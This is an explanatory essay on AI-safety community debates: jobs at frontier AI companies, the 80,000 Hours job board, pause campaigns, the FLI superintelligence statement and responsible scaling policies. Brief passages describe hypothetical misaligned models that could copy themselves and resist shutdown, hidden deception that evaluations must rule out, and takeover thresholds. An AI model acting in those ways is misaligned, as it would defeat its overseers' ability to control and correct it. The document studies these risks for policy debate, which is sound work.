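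That July, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) called for the board to drop OpenAI altogether. He cited the company's broken promise to its superalignment team, its secret agreements not to criticise the company, and former board member Helen Toner's account of how Sam Altman had misled the board of directors. He accepted that a few people might do good at OpenAI, but thought they would need unusual skill and a plan for resisting its culture, which a job board does not select for. He also thought the job board should not advertise jobs at Anthropic, though he considered that case less clear.

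Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied within two hours. He said he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe, and had recently cut the company's listings to information security and direct safety work. But he said the board recommends roles and does not endorse organisations. Even a reckless company wants to stop its models from leaking to competitors, and the world is better off if it succeeds. A security engineer could therefore do good at OpenAI whatever its leaders' motives.

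Raemon did not dispute the point about security, but asked how Barnes would recognise a capabilities job with "alignment" in the title. Raemon thought it 60% likely that one of the alignment jobs on the board was such a job. Barnes said he judged these jobs mainly by the team, and might stop listing a team that published no relevant safety research within about a year. He did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of its teams to be straightforward lies. Raemon thought OpenAI's written statements were worth little because it had already broken its promise of computing power.

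A commenter called Elizabeth questioned whether anyone needed the 80,000 Hours job board to tell them that OpenAI was hiring. She argued that anyone able to do useful safety work there would already know, so the listing would mainly reassure people who were hesitating. Jeff Kaufman, who defended the board's general approach, conceded that listing these safety jobs probably had little value, but he also thought it did little harm. The case for listing them is therefore weak, even if the jobs are good.

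Others argued about what a job listing implies. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would take it as an endorsement, even with a disclaimer, and proposed a separate section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was willing to endorse. He said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% of visitors read the listings that way, but nobody in the discussion had one. Oliver Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which fails at its job if it cannot give bad ratings. He drafted a notice comparing work at OpenAI to work at a large tobacco company. A commenter on the LessWrong cross-post of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* said it was irresponsible towards job-seekers not to warn them how OpenAI treated its employees.

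Barnes rewrote the notice twice. On 5 July he added that 80,000 Hours recommended specific jobs at OpenAI but not necessarily others. On 8 August he changed "recommend" to "post" and mentioned concerns about OpenAI's treatment of staff. For all three leading companies, he also replaced "considerations" about working there with "concerns about doing harm". Raemon called this an improvement, but OpenAI jobs stayed on the job board.

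In late August 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind, and said its listings for both companies covered only AI safety, policy and security. OpenAI still had an entry. The choice of listings probably matters more now, because the board has become more focused on AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board has stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. About 88% of its users over roughly the previous year had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI. The critics got narrower listings and blunter warnings, but 80,000 Hours never accepted that good people should stay away from a company because it does harm.

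### How profit decides who stays at the frontier

A further argument for distance applies even if everyone at the companies is sincere. Training the best models costs far more than donors can pay, so a company that wants to stay at the frontier needs investors or a large technology firm to supply money and computing power. Those backers expect a return, and they have reason to back a rival if they suspect that the company might withhold an expensive model for safety reasons that go beyond its legal liability. The company then falls behind. Eventually, only companies that act as if profit came first remain at the frontier, even if their founders wanted something else. Rogero applies this to Anthropic, which he thinks would lose its investors and "wither on the vine" if it fell behind its competitors.

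On this view, an unusual corporate structure offers little protection, because power lies with whoever controls the computers and the researchers. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Microsoft then offered to hire him and his colleagues, and most of the staff threatened to follow him, which would have left the board in charge of a company with few employees. Altman was reinstated within days.

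The argument is stronger against policy jobs than technical ones. A company has commercial reasons to want models that do what users ask, so it will pay for much technical safety research. It has much less reason to pay people to design rules that would restrict it. Someone could therefore regard policy work at Anthropic as ordinary corporate lobbying and still encourage alignment researchers to work there. The 80,000 Hours job board lists the companies' policy jobs alongside their technical ones.

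But AI companies have been able to sacrifice some profit and survive. OpenAI raised billions of dollars from Microsoft while it capped its investors' returns. Anthropic raised its money as a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. Leaders of rival companies may also share some motives other than money, and if they all act on those motives, none of them is put at a disadvantage. A company that drops a published safety commitment also risks looking untrustworthy to its staff, customers and regulators.

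Since then, OpenAI has tried to end its non-profit's direct control, and Anthropic has changed its pledge to pause. Both moves fit the argument's prediction, but they are only two cases, and they do not show whether investors forced the changes or the leaders changed their minds.

### Money, friendship and silence

Holly Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told anyone working at a frontier company to quit. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, because AI companies were small and newcomers might still shape their culture. She thinks ChatGPT ended that chance. In her view, one new employee cannot change a company of a thousand people that has duties to its investors and is racing its rivals, so the influence "goes entirely the other way".

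Elmore thinks the greatest harm of ties to AI companies is that they keep people silent about the danger. Some people cannot speak because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Others stay quiet because they want to remain employable at the companies or cooperate with people who work there, or because they defer to friends who think well of Anthropic. Most of these pressures affect people who have never worked for an AI company, so she does not think it is enough for critics to turn down jobs there.

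Cotton-Barratt said the idea that corruption was inevitable did not match his impression of the people he knew. He thought people who wanted jobs in AI policy faced more pressure to keep quiet than those who dealt with the companies. He added that if silence is the problem, some people should keep their distance, but not everyone needs to. He also said that company staff can have a better platform. He thought a safety paper Google DeepMind had recently published would have affected public debate much less if an unaffiliated group had written it. Elmore was unimpressed, because she would rather persuade the public that training ever larger models is wrong than take part in a debate among researchers.

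A commenter called Jason took no side on whether people should take jobs at AI companies, but suggested precautions for those who do. They could live on much less than they earn, keep enough friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave. He suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. Carlsmith took some precautions of this kind when he joined Anthropic. Such precautions might protect an employee's freedom to leave, but they do less to keep friends from staying quiet for that employee's sake.

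Critics can point to many ties between the AI safety community and Anthropic. Karnofsky and Carlsmith, both formerly of Open Philanthropy, now work at Anthropic, where Karnofsky's wife is president. Tallinn was an early investor in the company, and Paul Christiano, once a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, became an Anthropic trustee. Karnofsky also co-founded the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, which advises people about jobs at Anthropic.

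All of this is public, often because the people involved disclosed it, but it doesn't show why any of them acted as they did. Someone who believes that Anthropic makes the world safer will naturally want to fund it, work there or recommend it to others, so the ties may result from the belief instead of causing it. 80,000 Hours became more cautious about jobs at AI companies in 2024 despite its ties. But the events that worried it most were at OpenAI, so this is weak evidence of how it would respond to similar trouble at Anthropic.

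Ellen has made a related case against Anthropic's founders, claiming that they and OpenAI brought forward something like ChatGPT by a few years. Before starting the company, several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and had published research showing that models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. Their authorship is on record, but Ellen's claim about its effect is a guess about what others would have done. His case does not depend on bad motives, and his own account suggests better ones. He reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to build larger models quickly but not release them at once, so that there would be time to make them safe.

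The best evidence of capture would be people whose views changed after they joined a company and changed back after they left. One critic of OpenAI described such a friend, who had decided after much thought that its alignment work was good. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed. This is only one anecdote, and people who leave a company may have other reasons to think worse of it.

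Company shares can create a tie without anyone changing jobs. A forum commenter listed "giving to effective charities" among the good reasons to work at an AI company, and an employee whose shares have risen in value can give a great deal. A safety organisation that hopes for such gifts has an interest in the company's success, even if the company has never paid it anything. Elmore called it hazardous for individuals to invest in AI companies for much the same reason. Habryka has gone further, describing capabilities work done to donate the salary as worse than stealing customers' money for charity, as the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX did. Safety groups that rely on employees' gifts could show their independence by criticising the company when it deserves it, though outsiders would struggle to tell when they had withheld criticism.

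### Whether to criticise people who take the jobs

Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, argued that it is fair to criticise organisations, but not a person's choice of job unless that person asks for feedback. Eevee reasoned that outsiders seldom know why someone chose a job, and that people resent unwanted advice. The post followed a party in the San Francisco Bay Area where Eevee overheard someone jokingly criticise a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation that was also making AI more powerful. When readers took the post as a defence of capabilities researchers, Eevee explained that it was about people who do safety work at the companies.

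Few of the replies accepted this. Habryka said that a career probably accounts for most of a person's effect on the world, so it should affect their standing in a community that exists to do good. He knew of no career as harmful as work on frontier capabilities. He objected less to safety jobs, but warned that a company could hire talented EAs just by labelling a commercial job as safety work. The commenter levin thought tactful criticism would give people information they needed, and that confronting people who worked at FTX might have been very valuable. Larks agreed with the title but rejected the reasoning, saying that anyone would tell a friend not to drive drunk, even if the friend hadn't asked.

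Søren Elverlin described a party conversation with an Anthropic developer who worked on capabilities and put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, but seemed to have given safety little thought. *Agrippa's Shortform* complained of many such people at EA gatherings and asked why EA spaces still welcomed them. Agrippa thought that if any legal conduct besides sexual misconduct could get a person excluded, this should.

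Elmore made the dispute more personal. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, she replied "Sellout", and she called his long explanation "grade A cope". The journalist Mordechai Rorvig, who had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, wrote that her remark made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. Elmore shared his account with her readers in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a podcast appearance with Shapira, she extended the charge to people who agreed with much of what she said, accusing Eliezer Yudkowsky, Zvi Mowshowitz and Shapira himself of selling out the cause.

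Elmore's relations with effective altruism broke down. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says that she mostly stopped commenting on the EA Forum after its moderators reprimanded her for being upset that many of its members were "the problem". In a farewell message, she wrote that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for a frontier AI company, or attend social events where she had to be nice to them. One reader, who reported giving PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier posts, replied that it seemed unwise to write such people off. Others defended her, saying her complaint was about people who believed AI might well kill everyone and still stayed friendly with those building it.

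Social pressure can change which jobs people take, but it probably has the most effect on those who already have doubts. Scott Alexander similarly argued that shame works best on the companies most capable of feeling it. If the same is true of employees, shaming would leave the companies with staff who care less about the danger, though critics who think safety staff achieve nothing would not see this as a loss.

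### Whether the companies should employ fewer safety staff

If safety researchers at AI companies do more harm than good, it seems to follow that the companies should employ fewer of them. A commenter raised this with Ellen, asking whether he wanted OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to spend less on safety, or to hire less capable or less worried people.

Ellen said his view of jobs at AI companies depended on the work involved. In other industries, engineers make a machine safe by first limiting who can use it, where, and for what. He would welcome employees who did this for AI, though he thought company leaders would not approve, because they want systems that work everywhere. If a job was close to ceremonial, he would prefer the company to leave it unfilled and openly admit that it was being reckless.

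The commenter thought even a ceremonial job could be useful. A safety researcher can see what the company is doing, leave a written record of ignored warnings, and already be there if the company's politics change. Capabilities researchers may also take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried. Ellen replied that his view depended on whistleblowing. If employees exposed malpractice now, such as the use of copyrighted or illegal material in training data, he would have some hope that their presence did good. Another commenter thought insiders had nothing to reveal yet, since everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI, and expected insiders to speak out when the danger was close. Ellen feared that by then the companies would be too powerful to restrain.

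Jason asked Elmore what would happen if every EA at the frontier companies left at once. She said "almost nothing would change" there, but the movement outside would become clearer and more effective. Another reader wondered why the companies paid such high salaries to people who were not really helping. Will Aldred suggested that these employees might help a company make money without making it safer.

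That makes the critics' position consistent, but they still have to say how much safety staff speed up AI. If the effect is large, a mass resignation would slow the companies down, and Elmore is wrong that little would change. If it is small, Rogero's main objection is much weaker, and the case for leaving depends on reputation and silence, which are harder to measure. Someone who believes that almost all safety work at the companies is for show can accept that they should employ fewer people to do it. That view is hardest to defend for security work, since an engineer who stops someone from stealing a dangerous model has done something useful even if the employer is reckless. Raemon, who wanted OpenAI off the job board entirely, admitted that he had no decisive argument against listing its security jobs.

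## The case for campaigning openly for a halt

Refusing to work for AI companies does not by itself slow them down, so some critics campaign publicly for governments to stop frontier AI development. Before 2023, most of the AI safety community thought such a campaign would be hopeless or harmful. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. She collected the reasons she had heard for this view and argued with almost all of them (Grace, 2022).

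### What people assumed about slowing AI down

Grace thought the community judged the idea by an unfair standard. Its members had spent about fifteen years trying to design a superintelligence good enough to save the world, a goal they accepted was ambitious, yet they dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as unrealistic. Grace tentatively guessed that some efforts to slow AI would be good, but she did not demand a pause. She counted cutting funding, moving researchers to safer projects and halting particular kinds of work as ways to slow it.

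Grace challenged the common assumption that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by listing technologies that people had slowed or avoided out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Minor obstacles can also cause long delays. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. The list shows that restraint is common, but few of the technologies on it offered governments power over their rivals. Nuclear weapons did, and nine countries now have them, though Grace counts the effort to limit their spread as a success.

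Grace also pointed out that coordination does not always require a treaty, though people tended to imagine it as a world treaty that everyone would be tempted to break. The whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain from eating it. Similarly, if building superintelligence would probably kill the people who built it, accurate information might be enough to stop many of them. But they would have to believe it, and Karnofsky thinks too many people in AI do not believe in the risks or do not care.

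Her most detailed argument concerned the arms race. She imagined two players who each choose whether to build a weapon. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then changed the game so that building might kill everyone, which costs each player ten units. If neither player builds, neither gains or loses anything. Otherwise, your results are as follows:

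| | Only you build | Both build | Only the other player builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arms race | +9 | −1 | −10 |
| Building has a 50% chance of killing everyone | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| Building certainly kills everyone | −11 | −11 | −10 |

In an ordinary arms race, you do better by building whatever the other player does. On these numbers, that holds only when the chance of death is below 45%. Above 90% you should never build, and between the two you should copy the other player. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and extinction would surely be a loss more than ten times as large as the cost of the research. If that loss is 100 units, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, but the upper one stays at 90%. The model therefore supports a coordinated pause more than a unilateral one, because it gives a strong reason to hold back if the other player will too, and a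 much weaker one if the other player is going to build anyway.

Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, a misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, your rival puts all their effort into speed, and putting all of yours into safety reduces your chance of winning from 50% to zero. In the model, you should still put everything into safety, because half of the benefit of your safety work goes to your rival, who will probably win. That benefit would disappear if your rival ignored your research.

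Others feared that campaigning would betray friends at the AI companies. Grace thought "betrayal" was the wrong word. In a survey she cited, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%, so many researchers presumably wanted caution too. They might still punish the safety community for campaigning, but that practical risk did not make campaigning wrong. People outside the community could also campaign without endangering its friendships.

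Some of her other replies were weaker. She described conversations with Uber drivers and a make-up artist to show that ordinary people could understand the danger. She told those who thought a delay of a year or two was pointless that politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020. She was not worried that regulators would misunderstand AI, because badly designed rules slow industries down all the time. She had no decisive answer to people who wanted AI to advance quickly now so that progress would be smoother and safety researchers could study more advanced systems before a later slowdown. She thought those arguments could go either way.

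### What the campaigners want to stop

Campaigners have since made more specific demands, which differ in how much they would stop. PauseAI (2024) called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies were already selling stronger models by then, and PauseAI (2025) asked for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Both versions say that individual countries, especially the United States, should act immediately, but that nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others continue. PauseAI therefore wants a global pause. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites as precedents the treaties against blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

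MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, is more exact. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a public Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover runs much smaller than some that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous model. Yudkowsky had given a similar reason in TIME in March 2023, warning that a company might cross a critical line without noticing.

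The agreement would also ban research aimed at making frontier AI more capable. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, after four years a training run could produce an equally capable model with 1/81 of the computing. People could still develop narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

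The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforced the agreement, starting with diplomacy and sanctions if a country broke the rules. The halt could last for decades. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published a related draft treaty on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article IV of the draft would let an international agency stop even a permitted training run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour, and the run could resume only when the agency judged it safe.

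Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would go further in one respect by explicitly banning human-level AI as well as superintelligence. States would lower the treaty's computing limits as algorithms improved.

FLI's 2025 statement asks only for a prohibition on superintelligence and leaves the method open.

| | What would stop | Who would enforce it | When work could resume |
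|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general AI systems | Governments, under an international agreement | When people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Possibly after years of success in alignment, agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project |
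| FLI | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |

A commenter on Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) said that ControlAI, PauseAI and another protest group, Stop AI, all want a moratorium but disagree about what should happen after it. The commenter thought this disagreement would matter only if they first won a moratorium.

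According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence until 2040 because it thinks people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. A date is easier to explain than a set of scientific conditions, but alignment might still be unsolved by then.

### Elmore's case for asking the public

Holly Elmore made an early case for public campaigning in 2023. She had worked in animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with companies while others protest against them. She argued that nearly everyone in AI safety was on the negotiating side because, before ChatGPT, most outsiders treated the danger as science fiction. That had changed, and polls suggested that the public already agreed with the campaigners.

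In the week after FLI's March 2023 letter, the polling company YouGov found that 58–61% of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the poll and got 51%. In another poll that August, 82% said AI should develop slowly and deliberately, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Many people favour caution when asked, but agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Grace had similarly noted in 2022 that most people did not seem to consider AI the world's most pressing problem.

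Elmore argued that public support would help people who negotiate with the companies as well as protesters. The Alignment Research Center, for example, would have less reason to fear losing access to a company's models if that company needed an independent evaluation to reassure voters. People in AI safety had told her they wanted to copy the Humane League, an animal welfare group known for winning commitments from companies. She replied that the Humane League also holds protests, and that more radical groups make its requests look moderate.

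She chose a pause as the demand partly because it is hard to misunderstand, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything and few voters would know what "align AI" meant. A pause would also require companies to prove that their systems are safe, when at present everyone else has to prove that the systems are dangerous. Like Grace, she thought even clumsy regulation could help. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to assess a large project's environmental impact, and a similar delay would be very valuable if AI could become catastrophic within five years.

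Some people wanted to delay a pause until just before superintelligence, when researchers could study the models most like it. Elmore answered that nobody knows where that point is, that winning support for a pause could take years, and that a pause begun so close to superintelligence would be more dangerous to break. She admitted that historians cannot easily prove how much campaigning contributed to reforms such as votes for women. Her greatest fear was that a politician like Donald Trump would adopt the slogan and turn his opponents against it.

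### Whether it is honest to ask for less

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of Conjecture, also thought campaigning would work, but their main argument does not depend on its success. In *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023), they said many people had told them that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but was impossible. These people publicly supported more modest measures and kept quiet about what they really wanted, so that politicians and companies would take them seriously. An official who hears an expert ask only for better evaluations may reasonably conclude that the expert thinks they are enough. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, even if every statement is true, because it predictably leaves the listener believing something false.

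They said it had made their own work harder because people kept telling them that most of the AI safety community did not want to stop AGI. They also complained that Dario Amodei had used responsible scaling policies to make a moratorium look like "the most extreme version of an extreme position". They thought people who said a halt was outside the Overton window were helping to keep it there. They imagined Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center jointly declaring that AGI progress should stop, and safety staff at the companies then saying the same.

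A commenter objected that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest. For example, someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. The commenter also thought that "lie" was a loaded word for leaving something out. The follow-up post, *On Lies and Liars*, criticised people who said that lies of omission are not lies. OliviaJ, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, agreed that people who hide their beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but she thought the accusations of lying and cowardice were wrong. She used to make much the same complaint, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

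The wage example suggests that people may reasonably ask for less than they want if they do not hide what they want. By that standard, the conduct Leahy and Alfour describe is wrong, but declining to campaign is not always wrong. Carlsmith, for example, published his misgivings when he joined Anthropic. Hubinger favours conditional commitments and, as far as anyone can tell, does not secretly want something stronger. It is hard to know how many others hide their views, since Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations.

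### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI published a statement for people to sign, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which its introduction described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

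AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories when the statement launched. Zvi Mowshowitz soon counted 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and five Nobel laureates. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice both signed, as did Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

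FLI published a poll at the same time. According to its press release, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark, FLI's president, then said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that figure, because people who did not support the status quo did not necessarily oppose a race. But people at the companies had also worried about public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company had to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and stop it.

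Tegmark says he personally invited the heads of all the American frontier AI companies to sign, and none did, although Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. One person at a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. Tegmark offered employees the option of signing on condition that a chosen number of their colleagues signed too. A commenter from OpenAI said nobody there would suffer for signing, and suggested asking colleagues who had signed a petition for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Another commenter replied that employees might be more worried about how the company would treat them in future.

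The OpenAI commenter would not sign for other reasons. They thought laws based on the statement would turn out badly because nobody agrees what superintelligence is, or how to distinguish work on it from work on AI in general. They also thought a prohibition could drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, when safety depends on transparency. Another commenter, who had signed the 2023 statement, would gladly have signed this one without the condition about public support. They had seen Californian voters make bad decisions in referendums, and said the public had also opposed seatbelts and the smallpox vaccine. Someone else answered that humanity could have a say without a referendum.

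Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thought enforcing the prohibition would require a global body with almost unlimited power. He would have kept quiet if the statement had said never to build superintelligence, but he did not see how researchers could prove it safe while the prohibition lasted. Kokotajlo was surprised, because he had assumed FLI added the conditions for lifting the prohibition to win over people like Ball.

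Tegmark answered the complaint about definitions by saying that political will has to come first. He said people agreed to ban child labour before legislators decided exactly who was a child and what counted as labour. Ball replied that child labour is much easier to regulate. The two cases also differ in that everyone could recognise a child working in a factory, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and a company may not know whether its next training run will produce one. MIRI's solution is to limit computing power, which would also stop many models that are not superintelligent, so the choice of definition determines how much of the industry has to stop.

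Even supporters understood the statement differently. Russell described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Mowshowitz thought it would not affect ordinary AI development for years if its loudest opponents were right that superintelligence was still far off. Soares supported it but would have worded it differently, and MIRI wants to stop large training runs now. One commenter argued that a prohibition did not have to be a law, since biologists had voluntarily paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1975.

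Tegmark also wanted the statement to publicise his division of the community into two camps. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on LessWrong, called this framing counterproductive. A commenter proposed a third group, people uncertain enough to want to fund both alignment research and efforts to stop the race. Another commenter called that group "fake" and said almost nobody who claimed to belong to it really did both. The person who reposted Tegmark's essay on the EA Forum added that most of effective altruism's money and influence seemed to be on the side of racing, and that they no longer really thought of themselves as an effective altruist.

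## The case for smaller and conditional measures

Some people who think the world ought to stop building more powerful AI do not campaign for a pause. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI fairly soon and on roughly their present course. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a legally binding worldwide pause, possibly lasting decades, on research into more capable general models and on production of the chips that train them. Yet he had spent much of the previous few months promoting companies' responsible scaling policies (RSPs) instead.

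Karnofsky doubted that a campaign would produce the pause he wanted, and feared it would produce a partial one instead. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban on large training runs, making progress extremely fast once the ban ended. Badly designed rules might depend on companies' honesty, in which case the people most worried about the risks would stop developing AI while everyone else continued.

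He did not think every partial pause would be bad. He thought an American law with broad public support that banned training runs larger than current ones would probably do good even before other countries joined, because it would show them how serious the threat was, but that an executive order the next president would probably cancel would do harm. He had little confidence in either judgement. He also thought somebody should campaign for a pause, if only to find out how easily the public could be mobilised.

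One reader replied that polls already showed public support for a global pause, and that moral disapproval of AI research could achieve almost everything a law could. Another thought the public might support halting training but not halting chip production, which would effectively dismantle Nvidia. A third agreed with the first half of the post and asked how much Karnofsky's financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI had influenced the second half.

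### Starting with what can pass

People who share Karnofsky's outlook seek measures that legislators might accept soon. They want companies to publish their safety plans, submit to independent audits and report dangerous incidents, and they want the law to protect employees who raise concerns. They also want governments to acquire the staff and knowledge to supervise AI, which any government would need to enforce a pause or tell when to begin one.

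One argument for these measures comes from a June 2024 open letter by current and former OpenAI employees, which an analysis for the California State Assembly quoted. The employees wrote that AI companies had financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about the risks.

Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, gave several political reasons for starting with modest commitments. He cited research showing that American presidents tend to gain influence when they win votes in Congress, rather than use it up, and he expected early promises by AI companies to make later ones easier to obtain. He thought campaigners should immediately ask companies to accept strict conditions on future models, because companies give up possible future profits more readily than current ones. He also argued that once most companies have adopted a standard,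 a government has an obvious reason to impose it on the rest.

A conditional measure can also attract people who think the danger is remote, because if they are right, the restrictions never take effect and the companies carry on. But such a measure works only if the tests that trigger the restrictions are accurate. METR, which helped develop the idea of an RSP, warned that tests might miss real dangers or constantly raise false alarms.

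Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, recommended restraint for a different reason in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He observed that the AI safety community tends to pursue strategies that increase its own power, such as raising large sums and placing sympathetic people in governments and companies. He thought outsiders would resist this whatever the community's motives, and that the resistance would grow as more people realised how valuable control over AI was. He advised people to inform the public and help competent officials respond, and to stop thinking it was their job to make sure everything turned out well.

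A later reviewer on the forum thought Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue out of partisan politics in the United States. Ngo's advice also does not clearly favour small measures over a public campaign, since campaigners inform the public too. It is a stronger argument against plans that depend on a few insiders reaching powerful positions.

### How a conditional pause should work

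METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) and credited Paul Christiano with much of the design. A company with a good RSP would state which dangerous abilities its current safeguards could not handle, which safeguards it would need, and how it would test for those abilities in time. It would also say what it would do if the abilities arrived before the safeguards, and how outsiders could check that it had kept its word.

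In METR's first example, tests show that a model could guide someone through making a bioweapon. The company would then need a reliable way to stop users from getting this help, and enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it could not reliably block this help, it would have to keep everyone from using the model, including its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing further models with the same abilities. If it could do both, it could keep offering the model and developing others like it, and people would still benefit from the model's knowledge of medicine.

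Other abilities would be harder to contain. A model that could acquire money and computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles might become impractical to shut down, so the company might have to keep it in extremely secure settings or pause development. METR thought an RSP might require an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to a model that could.

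Hubinger described how such promises could grow into a system that prevents catastrophe. His plan depends on the difference between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought researchers could already do this reliably with careful work. A safety evaluation measures whether the model would try, and he said nobody yet knew how to do that reliably. The plan runs roughly as follows:

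1. Companies promise to stop when their models reach stated levels of ability, and to resume only when they meet stated safety targets.
2. While models are fairly weak, capability evaluations do most of the work, by showing that a model could not take over even if it tried.
3. Governments turn the promises into binding rules for every company.
4. Researchers learn to understand the inside of a model well enough to rule out hidden deception, and governments make that understanding a legal requirement.
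5. A company whose model might be able to take over must meet the requirement or stop scaling, which gives it a strong reason to move resources into the missing research.

Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction. The fourth step requires a scientific advance that nobody can schedule. He wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap where the safety test should go, because a test written in 2023 would probably measure the wrong thing. In the LessWrong discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, a critic worried that the resulting policies would be inadequate but seem plausible to governments, which would be worse than if they were obviously inadequate. The critic also doubted that capability evaluations were as dependable as Hubinger believed. To rule out misuse, testers must draw out a model's abilities as skilfully as anyone who will ever use it, including people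 with tools that do not exist yet.

Hubinger told pause campaigners that they must have some condition in mind for ending a pause, and should ask companies and governments to write it into RSPs. He said that anyone without such a condition wanted a permanent stop, which he thought unrealistic for now. Even for a permanent stop, he argued, the best route would be an RSP with thresholds that nobody could meet.

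Hubinger's complaint that campaigners had no concrete policy annoyed several readers. One thought that "stop building cutting-edge models" was hardly vaguer than a promise to stop after certain test results. Hubinger answered that nobody was willing to defend the one precise proposal, the six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter, and another reader immediately defended it. That reader doubted that the next generation of models would kill everyone, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger's complaint is also weaker now, because MIRI's later draft agreement sets numerical limits on training runs and is more exact than any RSP was in 2023.

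### Whether the thresholds mean anything

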